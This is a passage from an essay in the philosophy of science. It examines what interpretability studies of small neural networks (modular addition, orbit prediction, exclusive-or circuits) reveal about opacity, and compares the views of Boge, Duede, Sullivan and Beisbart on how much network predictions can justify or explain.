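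The Pizza method, unlike the Clock, fails when the two numbers sit opposite each other on the dial. The numbers 10 and 4 add up to 2, and 11 and 5 add up to 4, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross, so the method can't tell the sums apart. The trained network made up for this by using several circles with different spacings. It answered 32.8 per cent of the sums correctly with only one circle left in place and 91.4 per cent with three. Zhong and colleagues also isolated a circle and compared the network's outputs with formulas for the two methods. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

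Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention of varying strength. Below a fairly sharp threshold the networks tended towards the Pizza, and above it towards the Clock. The threshold was higher in wider networks. Many networks used neither algorithm. Among networks that added perfectly, only 34 per cent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Others put the numbers on a line or on looping curves in three dimensions, which the researchers left for later detailed analysis.

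This supports the claim that a network's designers don't fix its content. The people who trained these networks gave them all the same task, which left open the method they would use. They also chose the strength of the attention, which strongly affected the method, but they had to examine the trained networks to learn which method their choice had led to. Someone who writes a program for modular addition knows which method it uses before running it. Designers can still influence a network's content without writing it, though. Now that the threshold is known, they can make the Clock likely by strengthening the attention.

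A critic could reply that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method, much as two simulations can solve the same equations in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind such networks. Both descriptions may be correct at their own level of detail, but a user who wants to know where a network is likely to go wrong needs the more detailed one, because only the Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial.

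### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the addition experiments, researchers recovered a method that they could state in full. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues instead tested whether a network had learned a known theory. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

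To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on small new tasks and watched how it generalised. A physicist who knows the masses, relative positions and velocities in a solar system can use them for many purposes, so they made up 100 data sets in which the correct output was a simple function of those quantities. If the network had organised what it had learned around them, it should have given similar outputs for solar systems in similar states. It often didn't, and it often gave similar outputs for very different states.

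They also trained it to output the gravitational force on a planet, which should be

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$. With one per cent of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, its estimates for the rest were poor. On a larger set of solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's estimates. It returned a different formula for each of five samples, such as a force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a check, they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, and from that model's estimates the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

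Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had pieced together separate rules of thumb. They have good evidence that it doesn't readily *use* Newtonian quantities in new tasks. The five strange formulas are weaker evidence. A search program returns its best formula even when the estimates follow no law, so these may be poor fits rather than laws that the network contains. The extra training also altered the network, much as data planing replaces the original network with a new one. Above all, a negative result removes little what-opacity, because it rules out only one answer to what the network uses to predict orbits so well.

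*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offered another answer. A planet attracted only by its sun moves in an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler found decades before Newton explained why. A network can therefore predict such orbits by fitting an ellipse to the positions so far and continuing the curve, without calculating forces. Liu and colleagues first found a more basic fault in the earlier network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own arbitrary starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Because it had learned this only roughly, it could hardly calculate distances.

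So Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as continuous numbers, added noise during training to keep errors from building up, and varied how many past positions a network could see. Newton's mechanics needs only two. For short time steps $h$,

$$\mathbf{r}_{n+1} \approx 2\,\mathbf{r}_n - \mathbf{r}_{n-1} + h^2\,\mathbf{a}_n,$$

where $\mathbf{a}_n$ is the acceleration that the force produces. The two weights fitted to the spring have exactly this form. The spring's acceleration is $-x$, so for $h = 0.1$ the formula gives weights of 1.99 and −1, and the force is responsible for the 0.01 by which the first weight falls short of 2.

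They then looked for forces and ellipses with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, with the weights chosen so that the sum matches a given quantity as closely as possible. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity the best probe captured.

| Past positions the network could see | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
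| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |

Liu and colleagues infer that the networks with the shorter memory calculate forces and those with the longer memory fit ellipses. The networks with the longer memory also predicted better, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise.

This is a plausible explanation of the earlier failure, though their test system was simpler, and probes show only that information is present. The sun's pull had the same strength throughout these simulations, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and any network that encodes the position also contains information about the force. The deletions in the addition network are stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues also concede that probing requires people to know in advance what to look for. They could compare Newton's theory with Kepler's because both were already known.

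We also can't tell what part of a network has learned just from knowing what it was designed to do. Some programs that learn to control machines contain a component, called a world model, that is meant to predict the effects of actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three such programs on simple simulated systems such as a pendulum. Programs that worked from camera images could earn high rewards even though their world models predicted badly, sometimes after only a few steps. For one program, the researchers removed the components trained to estimate rewards and choose actions, and made it plan with its world model alone. It then did much worse on the pendulum, so the other components had been making up for the bad predictions. Training had only partly taught the world model to do what its name described. The name was still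 useful, like the false friction in the tuned spring, because the researchers could use it to decide what to test.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even when researchers find a description that passes their tests, other descriptions may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute "exclusive or". It had two hidden layers of three nodes each, with about 25 parameters in total, so they could search it exhaustively.

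They tried both of the usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, and then interpret its nodes. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. On average, each allowed more than 500 consistent ways of reading its nodes as logical operations such as "and" and "or", for a total of 45,543 explanations. The second strategy is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that match its steps. To count as a match, changing a value inside the network must alter the output just as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm would. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

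The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two nodes to five, the typical number of explanations under the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

Some of this abundance comes from insisting on yes-or-no readings. The first hidden node of the handmade "exclusive or" network adds the two inputs. Suppose we duplicate that node and split its output weight equally between the two. Each node then has the value 0, 1 or 2. If a reader draws the line between 0 and 1, the node computes "or", and if she draws it between 1 and 2, it computes "and". She can read the original as "or" and the copy as "and", or the reverse, and either way her readings determine the right output. But both nodes do the same thing, and "adds the inputs" describes each of them unambiguously.

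The account of modular addition is less exposed to this problem, because Nanda and colleagues described nearly all of the network's output weights and showed that deleting the rest did not harm its performance. By contrast, a circuit as Méloux and colleagues define it may ignore most of the network. They suggest stricter rules, under which an explanation must also account for the parts it leaves out. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour may be content with any explanation that lets her do so, and physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities.

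Uniqueness matters less for what-opacity than it might seem from the number of explanations. In all 45,543 of them, the network uses both inputs, but the steps in between differ. The steps of a handwritten program can also be described in more than one way, but its author can at least report which description she had in mind, whereas a trained network has no author who could do this.

### Putting learned features into words

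Some researchers now put practical use first when they study large networks. Neel Nanda, first author of the addition study, describes in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team turned to problems where it can test whether interpretability helps with today's models. Anthropic has published methods for turning a language model's internal activity into text.

One such method, from December 2025, is Activation Oracles, which Anthropic describes as training language models to answer questions about their own activations in natural language. Asking a model to explain itself in the ordinary way often produces a fluent but false account, whereas these questions are about recorded internal activity. The answers can still be wrong, and even a correct one, such as "the model is thinking about rhyme", identifies a feature but not the mechanism that uses it. What-opacity concerns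 the features, so if these answers become reliable, people could reduce it in large models while how-opacity stays roughly the same. That would fit Boge's view that the two are separate.

In 2022 Boge argued that networks differ from human discoverers partly because they can't describe their features in words. He developed the point in Boge (2024), *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. On the modest account he adopts, human concepts are fairly stable representations that a creature can revise and recombine. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat seems to combine several concepts. Boge hesitates to credit networks with concepts because they make odd mistakes and show little sign of consciousness. He proposes that they have *functional concept proxies* instead. These are substructures that give a network abilities similar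 to or better than those that concepts give people, but they sometimes fail in ways that reveal how they differ from concepts.

A study by Vafa and colleagues seems to be a good example. They trained networks on records of the board game Othello and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often contained errors, yet the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as those on the real one. The networks had something that served as a concept of the board for choosing legal moves but was inadequate for reconstructing the board.

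The idea also changes Boge's position slightly. In 2022 he told a referee that a network's internal model exists nowhere until scientists construct it, but a proxy is part of the network and functions whether or not anyone interprets it. He now adds that his argument may apply to other flexible learning programs besides deep networks, which largely answers Søgaard's objection about kernel machines.

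Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around him. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed through accidental features of their data and fail elsewhere. Boge worries about an "actually smart Hans", a network that succeeds through features that generalise well but for which humans have no concept. He writes that such a network "would likely be unable to sensibly communicate its findings to us".

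Methods that translate a network's activity into text only partly address this worry. They supply words that the network lacks, but those words come from human language. If people have no concept for a feature, translating it into text doesn't give them one. The translation can at best describe the feature in a roundabout way, or it may mislead the reader by using the nearest familiar term.

People can sometimes fill that gap by studying the network. The Pizza method is not an obvious way to add, and nobody had described it before Zhong and colleagues found it. They worked it out from the pattern of the network's errors and outputs, using some geometry, and a reader can now learn it in a few minutes. The looping curves in their other networks are still unexplained. They might be worked out the same way, or they might need mathematics that nobody has thought of applying. It is hard to tell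 which in advance, since multiplication modulo a prime also looked unreadable until somebody tried the right transform.

### Does recovery make it a difference of degree?

Someone who thinks simulations and networks differ only in degree can cite the addition network. Its 220,000 parameters looked impossible to interpret, but after enough work researchers explained them with a page of trigonometry. If work can remove what-opacity, perhaps what-opacity was only ever a large amount of work left to do.

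But the work required a hypothesis rather than just more calculation. A computer could list all 12,769 outputs in a moment, every weight was on file, and everyone knew the function the network had learned. People lacked a description of the quantities between input and output, and following more steps wouldn't have provided it. Somebody had to suspect that the network was using sines and cosines, and then test the suspicion. With multiplication, applying more computing power to the wrong transform would only have confirmed that the method looked messy. The user of the simulated spring, by contrast, had the equations from the start.

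After the recovery, the owner of the addition network is in much the same position as a programmer who wrote the trigonometric method herself. She now knows what the method is, and lacks only knowledge of its consequences. If she wants to know which sum comes closest to a wrong answer, for example, she can work it out from the description. This is what we would expect if what-opacity were a separate gap that people can close. Being able to close it doesn't show that it was only ignorance of consequences all along.

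The successes count against the stronger claim that trained networks are what-opaque by nature. Humphreys's definition concerns what a person knows at a given time, and people now know things about the addition network that they didn't know when it was trained. Designers can also reduce what-opacity in advance, as Liu and colleagues did by limiting a network to two past positions. What-opacity also comes in degrees, since people may know nearly all of one network's content, a little of another's and most of a tuned climate model's. But these degrees reflect only how much of the content people know, and someone who knows all of it can still be unable to follow a long calculation.

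All of these recoveries, like the physical tests of weather models, relied on a hypothesis that somebody already had or could form. The network for the heavy Higgs boson would be a harder and more useful case. A physicist who thinks she has identified what the network learned beyond the seven masses could test her proposal by adding it as an eighth quantity to the inputs of the shallow network, which scored 0.816 with all the existing features. If the proposal is right and complete, the score should rise to about 0.885, the deep network's score.

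## What follows for justification and understanding on each view?

Physicists have to decide what to do with the output of the network for the heavy Higgs boson, even though no one yet knows what it learned beyond the seven masses. They may ask whether to believe the output, which is a question of justification, or whether it helps them see why collisions turn out as they do, which is a question of understanding. People can have justification without understanding. For example, Balmer had good grounds for trusting his formula for the hydrogen lines long before anyone could explain it.

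### Two errors that can cancel

The error of a simulation has two parts. Let $s$ be the number that the program prints, $e$ the exact solution of its equations and $w$ the true value in the world. Then

$$s - w = (s - e) + (e - w).$$

Verification tests whether the first difference is small, and validation tests whether the second is. The simulated spring with false friction shows why it helps to check them separately. Its user had set the friction to 0.1, which happened to offset the growth caused by time steps of 0.1. After 100 units of time, the real weight and the simulated one both swing with an amplitude of about 1, so $s - w$ is close to zero. But the exact solution of an equation with that much friction has shrunk to 0.7 per cent of its starting size, so $s - e$ is about 0.99 and $e - w$ is about −0.99. Refining the time steps would reveal these errors, but comparing the output with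 the real spring would not.

When nobody has specified any equations, there is no $e$, and a network's user can measure only the total error. Programmers can still do some verification, such as checking whether their code computes gradients correctly. In the "exclusive or" example, the untrained network gave 0.6 where the target output was 0, so the loss was 0.18 and should have changed at a rate of 0.6 with respect to the final bias. Raising the bias by 0.001 raises the loss to 0.1806005, a rate of 0.6005, so the code is probably right. Programmers can also check that training has converged and that the finished network gives the same output on another computer. But these checks cover only the arithmetic and the training procedure. The capped and uncapped networks for the spring would both pass, because both fit the training data perfectly.

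Sometimes there is a substitute for $e$. Cosmologists have trained a network to reproduce the results of simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe, a case Beisbart discusses. They can compare the network with the simulation for as many settings as they have the computing power to simulate. Where no simulation exists, users can test for properties that any correct answer must have, if they know enough about the subject to identify them. For instance, doubling the swing of a spring should double the predicted position, and the capped network fails that test.

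Justification therefore has to depend more on validation. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 new cases without a mistake. If its true error rate were $p$, the probability of this would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops below 5 per cent once $p$ exceeds 0.3 per cent. The user can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.3 per cent, however little she knows about the network. But the calculation applies only if future cases come from the same source as the test cases, which was not true of the cloud network in a climate model.

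### Justification from reliability

In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, a theory of justification for simulations that doesn't require anyone to follow the computation. In the version that Buijsman and Durán quote, a person's belief in a result is justified if the belief comes from a reliable computer simulation. The theory is externalist, meaning a fact about the simulation can justify the belief even if the believer couldn't explain that fact.

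A simulation needs more than a good score to count as reliable in this sense. The evidence can include verification and validation, tests of whether the result survives changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Buijsman and Durán think the theory also applies to machine learning, and the definition allows us to replace "simulation" with "trained network". But there is usually less of this evidence for networks. Verification covers less, and networks that score equally well can behave differently under stress tests, as the 50 image-recognition networks did.

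A harder problem is that reliability depends on the range of cases. The cloud network was reliable until the sea surface warmed by more than 4 kelvin. Forecasts for 3 kelvin and 5 kelvin come from the same network, so the definition by itself can't separate the justified belief from the unjustified one. Buijsman and Durán concede that the theory leaves open how the kinds of evidence fit together and over what range a model counts as reliable. A simulation's equations give some guidance about that range, but the user of a network has to find it by trial or learn which features of the data the network uses. Not knowing those features (what-opacity) can therefore weaken justification too, even on a theory designed to make opacity harmless.

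Knowledge of the target can sometimes provide a good reason to trust a network's predictions without looking inside it. Buijsman and Durán cite biologists who attribute AlphaFold2's accuracy to an essentially complete library of known structures for single protein domains, the compact units from which proteins are built. A new protein will therefore seldom differ much from everything in the training data. Other biologists they cite warn that although AlphaFold2 can accurately predict the fold of a single haemoglobin chain, in nature the chain never takes that fold on its own or without the haem group it normally holds. The prediction is correct for the working protein but would mislead someone who wanted to know what an isolated chain does.

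The philosophers John Symons and Ramón Alvarado argue that trust in simulations should rest on established theory as well as on empirical evidence and good engineering. Few networks meet that standard. It seems too strict for a case that closely resembles thousands of successful tests, since that record alone is strong evidence, but it seems about right for predictions about a climate warmer than any in the training data.

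Kaminski (2019), in *Gründe geben* ("Giving Reasons"), raises the different worry that reliability may be the wrong kind of reason for some decisions. He mentions systems that select job applicants or estimate whether an offender will reoffend. An applicant who asks why she was rejected presumably wants to hear about her application, not the system's success rate. This objection matters less for most of science, because when physicists sort collisions, for example, they aren't making decisions about people who are owed an explanation.

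### Is relying on a network like relying on a thermometer or an expert?

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning but denies that any familiar justification explains why. The general track record of deep learning can't justify this reliance, because nobody has counted the failed attempts. A particular network's score on test data can't justify it by itself either. In many real data sets, extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test set may miss kinds of cases that matter.

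Duede argues that a network lacks the kind of causal connection with its target that some scientific instruments have. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron out of a gas atom, an electric field accelerates the electron, and it frees more electrons until the charge is large enough to measure. People can rely on such instruments without a theory of them. Seventeenth-century astronomers couldn't explain refraction, but Galileo kept improving his telescopes, because lenses bend light the same way whether or not anyone knows why. A computer has to run a network, but the network's output depends on the function it learned.

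He also counts simulations as instruments, but ones that work by carrying out a theory. Scientists trust them because they know which principles the program applies and under what conditions those principles hold. With a network, scientists know every multiplication but not which principles, if any, the multiplications apply.

Experts are different again, because they have reasons that others can examine. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and reviewers approved the proof. Duede argues that this is acceptable only because somebody in the chain has checked the proof. Even if a network has reasons for its output, nobody can check them. Methods such as saliency maps estimate how changing the input would change the output, and users then have to guess what the network was responding to. Duede concludes that deep learning needs a new account of reliability,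 which he expects to draw on experiments on the networks themselves.

His contrast with physical instruments is less sharp than it looks. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, and a person without any theory of metals would discover this limit of her thermometer only by trial. But she has to vary only the temperature, whereas the Higgs network takes 21 low-level inputs, and trying just ten values of each in every combination would require $10^{21}$ runs. Calibrating the network by trial is hopeless unless somebody already has an idea of which combinations matter.

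Duede also writes that with instruments based on theory "nothing is out of our hands". That may not be true of the Hamburg climate model, since its modellers made corrections that unexpectedly doubled its warming. By contrast, researchers now know the trigonometry one small network uses to add numbers, so they can trust it for the same reasons they would trust a program somebody wrote. Whether a network belongs in Duede's new category therefore seems to depend on what people have found out about it, and can change as they learn more.

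### Weak links and missing features

Scientists may be justified in making a prediction without understanding why the predicted thing happens. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan (2022) blames "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, and thinks opacity is seldom the cause. Boge quotes her remarks on Schelling's segregation model, which in 1971 showed only how mild preferences about neighbours *could* produce segregation. About twenty years later, research provided some evidence that such preferences do influence where people live, and the model began to explain real segregation without anyone needing to learn more about the program.

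Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. It had surprising trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected that the reason was that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little. This suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which makes its link to the causes of disease uncertain.
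- Another network recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors have extensive evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer, so the link is strong.
- A third network looked at photographs of pairs of people from dating sites and judged which person in each pair was gay. It was right for 91 per cent of the pairs of men and 83 per cent of the pairs of women when it had five photographs of each person. Its makers took this as support for a theory that traces sexual orientation to hormones before birth. But some of the features it picked up were grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Here the link is very weak.

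This comparison shows that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because Sullivan kept opacity the same throughout. To test whether opacity matters, she would need to compare two networks with equally strong outside evidence, one readable and one not. Researchers also discovered that two of the links were weak partly by reducing what-opacity, that is, by working out what the networks relied on.

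Sullivan allows for some of this. She agrees that a user who knows only the inputs and outputs can understand very little, and she relies on indirect methods such as saliency maps to give a general picture. But she denies that anyone needs to know how training produced the individual weights, and Boge agrees.

She also notes that her examples all involve inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion. In later work she argues that when this risk is greater, scientists need both stronger outside evidence and more transparency about how the model reaches its conclusions. So she would presumably require more of both for Deep Patient than for a network that sorts galaxies by shape.

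An imaginary case shows where Sullivan and Boge still disagree. Suppose the melanoma network flags a mole that looks harmless to every dermatologist, and a biopsy finds cancer. The evidence linking appearance to cancer is as good as ever, but the doctors don't know which feature of this mole indicated cancer. Sullivan expects newly discovered visual patterns to improve understanding once researchers investigate them. But researchers can't investigate a pattern until they have identified it, so Boge seems right that the unknown feature is a further obstacle.

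### When discovery may outrun understanding

Boge describes three steps from a network to an understanding of the world. Scientists first decide what the inputs and outputs mean. After training, they establish what the network represents, then use background knowledge to connect that to a mechanism. Labels make the later steps easier. For example, physicists who label simulated collisions "heavy Higgs" and "background" already have a theory of what a high output would indicate.

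He thinks that discovery is most likely to outrun understanding when four conditions hold together:

1. Scientists are exploring, without much theory to guide them.
2. They use an unsupervised network, which receives no labels.
3. The network leads them to an unexpected discovery.
4. Understanding the discovery requires radically new concepts.

Particle physicists already experiment with a suitable kind of network, the autoencoder. It compresses its input in a narrow middle layer and is trained to reconstruct the input from the compressed version. Suppose two detector readings are normally equal and the middle layer passes on only their average. The network reproduces the readings (3, 3) exactly but turns (3, 5) into (4, 4), so the sum of the squared errors is 2. A large error marks an event as unusual, and physicists don't need a theory of what might have caused the event to use this method.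 In a test on simulated data, an autoencoder could detect anomalies even when its training data contained some, provided there weren't too many.

A physicist can see which regularity an odd event broke when there are only two readings, but she may know only that the event was odd when there are hundreds of readings and a middle layer that nobody has interpreted. Boge recalls that Isidor Rabi asked "Who ordered that?" about the unexpected discovery of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron.

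Scientists have needed new concepts before, as the hydrogen lines show, but the physicists who studied those lines had a short formula that described the pattern. In the case Boge fears, scientists would lack both the concepts for a mechanism and a description of the pattern it has to explain. He doesn't predict that this will happen, and he grants that understanding can be hard to get in much less extreme cases.

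### Does the network contain an explanation?

Beisbart asked in 2025 what it takes to understand why something happened, and tried to find conditions that fit most theories of explanation. On his account, a person needs an explanation that is correct, at least in its central respects, and must accept it on good grounds. She must also be able to reason with it, for instance about what would have happened if the circumstances had been slightly different.

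He then imagines a scientist who has trained a network on weather data and used it to predict a thunderstorm. We can write the prediction as an argument. The measurements at the start were $x$. The weather develops so that the function $f$, which the network computes, gives the correct later values. So the later values will be $y = f(x)$. The argument may well be sound, but the premise about $f$ isn't recognisably a law, a cause or a mechanism. For a simulation, scientists can break the corresponding premise down into the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids in general and help to explain many other things. Perhaps the network's $f$ also breaks down into something explanatory, but the scientist typically doesn't know whether it does.

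She can believe that there is an explanation in the network, but she can't reason with it, just as someone can trust that a friend knows where the party is without knowing the address herself. Beisbart disagrees on this point with Erasmus and colleagues, who would accept the deduction from eleven million weights as an explanation.

The scientist could run the network again with drier air and see whether it still predicts the storm. Beisbart thinks this might give her a sense of how the parts of the weather are connected, which is worth having. But she would get the answers without having an explanation from which they follow.

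Researchers have occasionally shown that a network contains an explanation. One group trained a network on the observed orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out", because the group had built Newton's second and third laws into the network and designed its connections to represent forces between pairs of bodies.

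He thinks networks can still aid understanding, because scientists can learn more from many runs than from one. In one study, climate scientists ran a trained model of global temperature (of a simpler type than a neural network) with and without the human influence on the Earth's energy balance. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included that influence. This supports the conclusion that people are causing at least part of the warming, provided that no other cause changed at the same time. The scientists didn't have to look inside the model, though they would still have needed physics to explain *how* the influence warms the planet.

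Beisbart makes both Sullivan's and Boge's positions more precise. Against Sullivan, he points out that strong evidence that a network tracks real correlations doesn't show that it contains an explanation. He broadly agrees with Boge but adds the condition that the network must *use* the explanation to make its predictions. Researchers tested for something like this in the addition network by deleting its sines and cosines, and its performance collapsed.

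The imaginary mole shows how much the three views differ. Sullivan would want to know how good the evidence is that appearance indicates cancer. Boge would want to know which feature of the image the network used. If that was a faint ring of colour, Beisbart could still object that the ring is a sign of the cancer and doesn't explain why the cancer developed. These demands are compatible, and a doctor who wants to understand the disease has to meet all of them.

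### When opacity makes no practical difference

Duede has also argued that opacity often doesn't weaken justification, because scientists use a network only to suggest a hypothesis, which they then support in other ways. His best example concerns mathematical knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by geometric quantities and by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called its signature. They suspected a connection between the two but couldn't say what it was, so they trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time.

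They then used gradients to find the three geometric quantities that contributed most to the predictions. They used these to define a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. They found knots that violated the conjecture, revised it and proved the revised version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it would be just as good if the network had been right only by luck.

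The dispute about justification is irrelevant here, but what-opacity is somewhat relevant, because the mathematicians arrived at their conjecture by finding out which inputs mattered. Duede replies that the inputs were never hidden, and that the mathematicians could simply have tried different combinations of them. That is true, but trying combinations is also a way to find out what the network relies on.

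In another of his examples, seismologists trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. It scored 0.85 on the same AUC scale that physicists used for the Higgs networks, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. The gap gave the seismologists reason to think the theory could be improved. They compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three measures of stress that accounted for nearly all the variation in them. The improved theory then needs its own supporting evidence.

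An AI system can also produce a final result whose justification doesn't depend on the system. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many results in computer science had relied. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. We have $n$ variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_5$ is false, or $x_7$ is true", and want to know whether some choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps. According to the hypothesis, there is a fixed number $c > 0$ such that no algorithm can solve every case in fewer than about $2^{cn}$ steps. Aaronson (2026) reports that the model's algorithm needs a time of roughly

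$$\exp\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right).$$

Since $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows without limit, this is eventually smaller than $2^{cn}$ for every positive $c$, and so the hypothesis is false.

Lance Fortnow covered the result that month in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A program such as Lean can check this kind of proof, and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. Once a proof has passed, nobody needs to know which features the model relied on or how reliable the model is, because the proof would still be good even if the model produced nine bad proofs for every good one. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the hypothesis they have in mind, which is a little like validation, but they can do this by reading a few definitions.

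Most scientific predictions don't come with anything like a proof. The philosophical differences start to matter when scientists want to rely on a network's output before they can check it independently, such as a forecast for a much warmer climate. None of these philosophers has written a checklist for that situation, so some of the advice in this table is inferred from their arguments.

| View | Testing | Interpretability research | Unexplained predictions |
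|---|---|---|---|
| Computational reliabilism (Buijsman and Durán) | Combine several kinds of evidence and state the range of cases they cover | Helpful as extra evidence, but not required | Believe them within that range |
| Duede | Don't rely on test scores alone | Develop it as a new source of justification | Use them freely as suggestions; justify them further before treating them as findings |
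| Sullivan | Look for outside evidence linking the model to its target, and more of it when errors are costly | A general picture of what the model relies on is often enough | Treat them as pointers to possible explanations |
| Boge | Find out which features of the data the predictions depend on | Needed, but may fail where scientists lack the concepts | Accept confirmed discoveries, but don't expect understanding to follow automatically |
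| Beisbart | Vary the inputs over many runs to find relevant causes | Find out whether the network contains an explanation and uses it | Don't mistake a correct prediction for an explanation |
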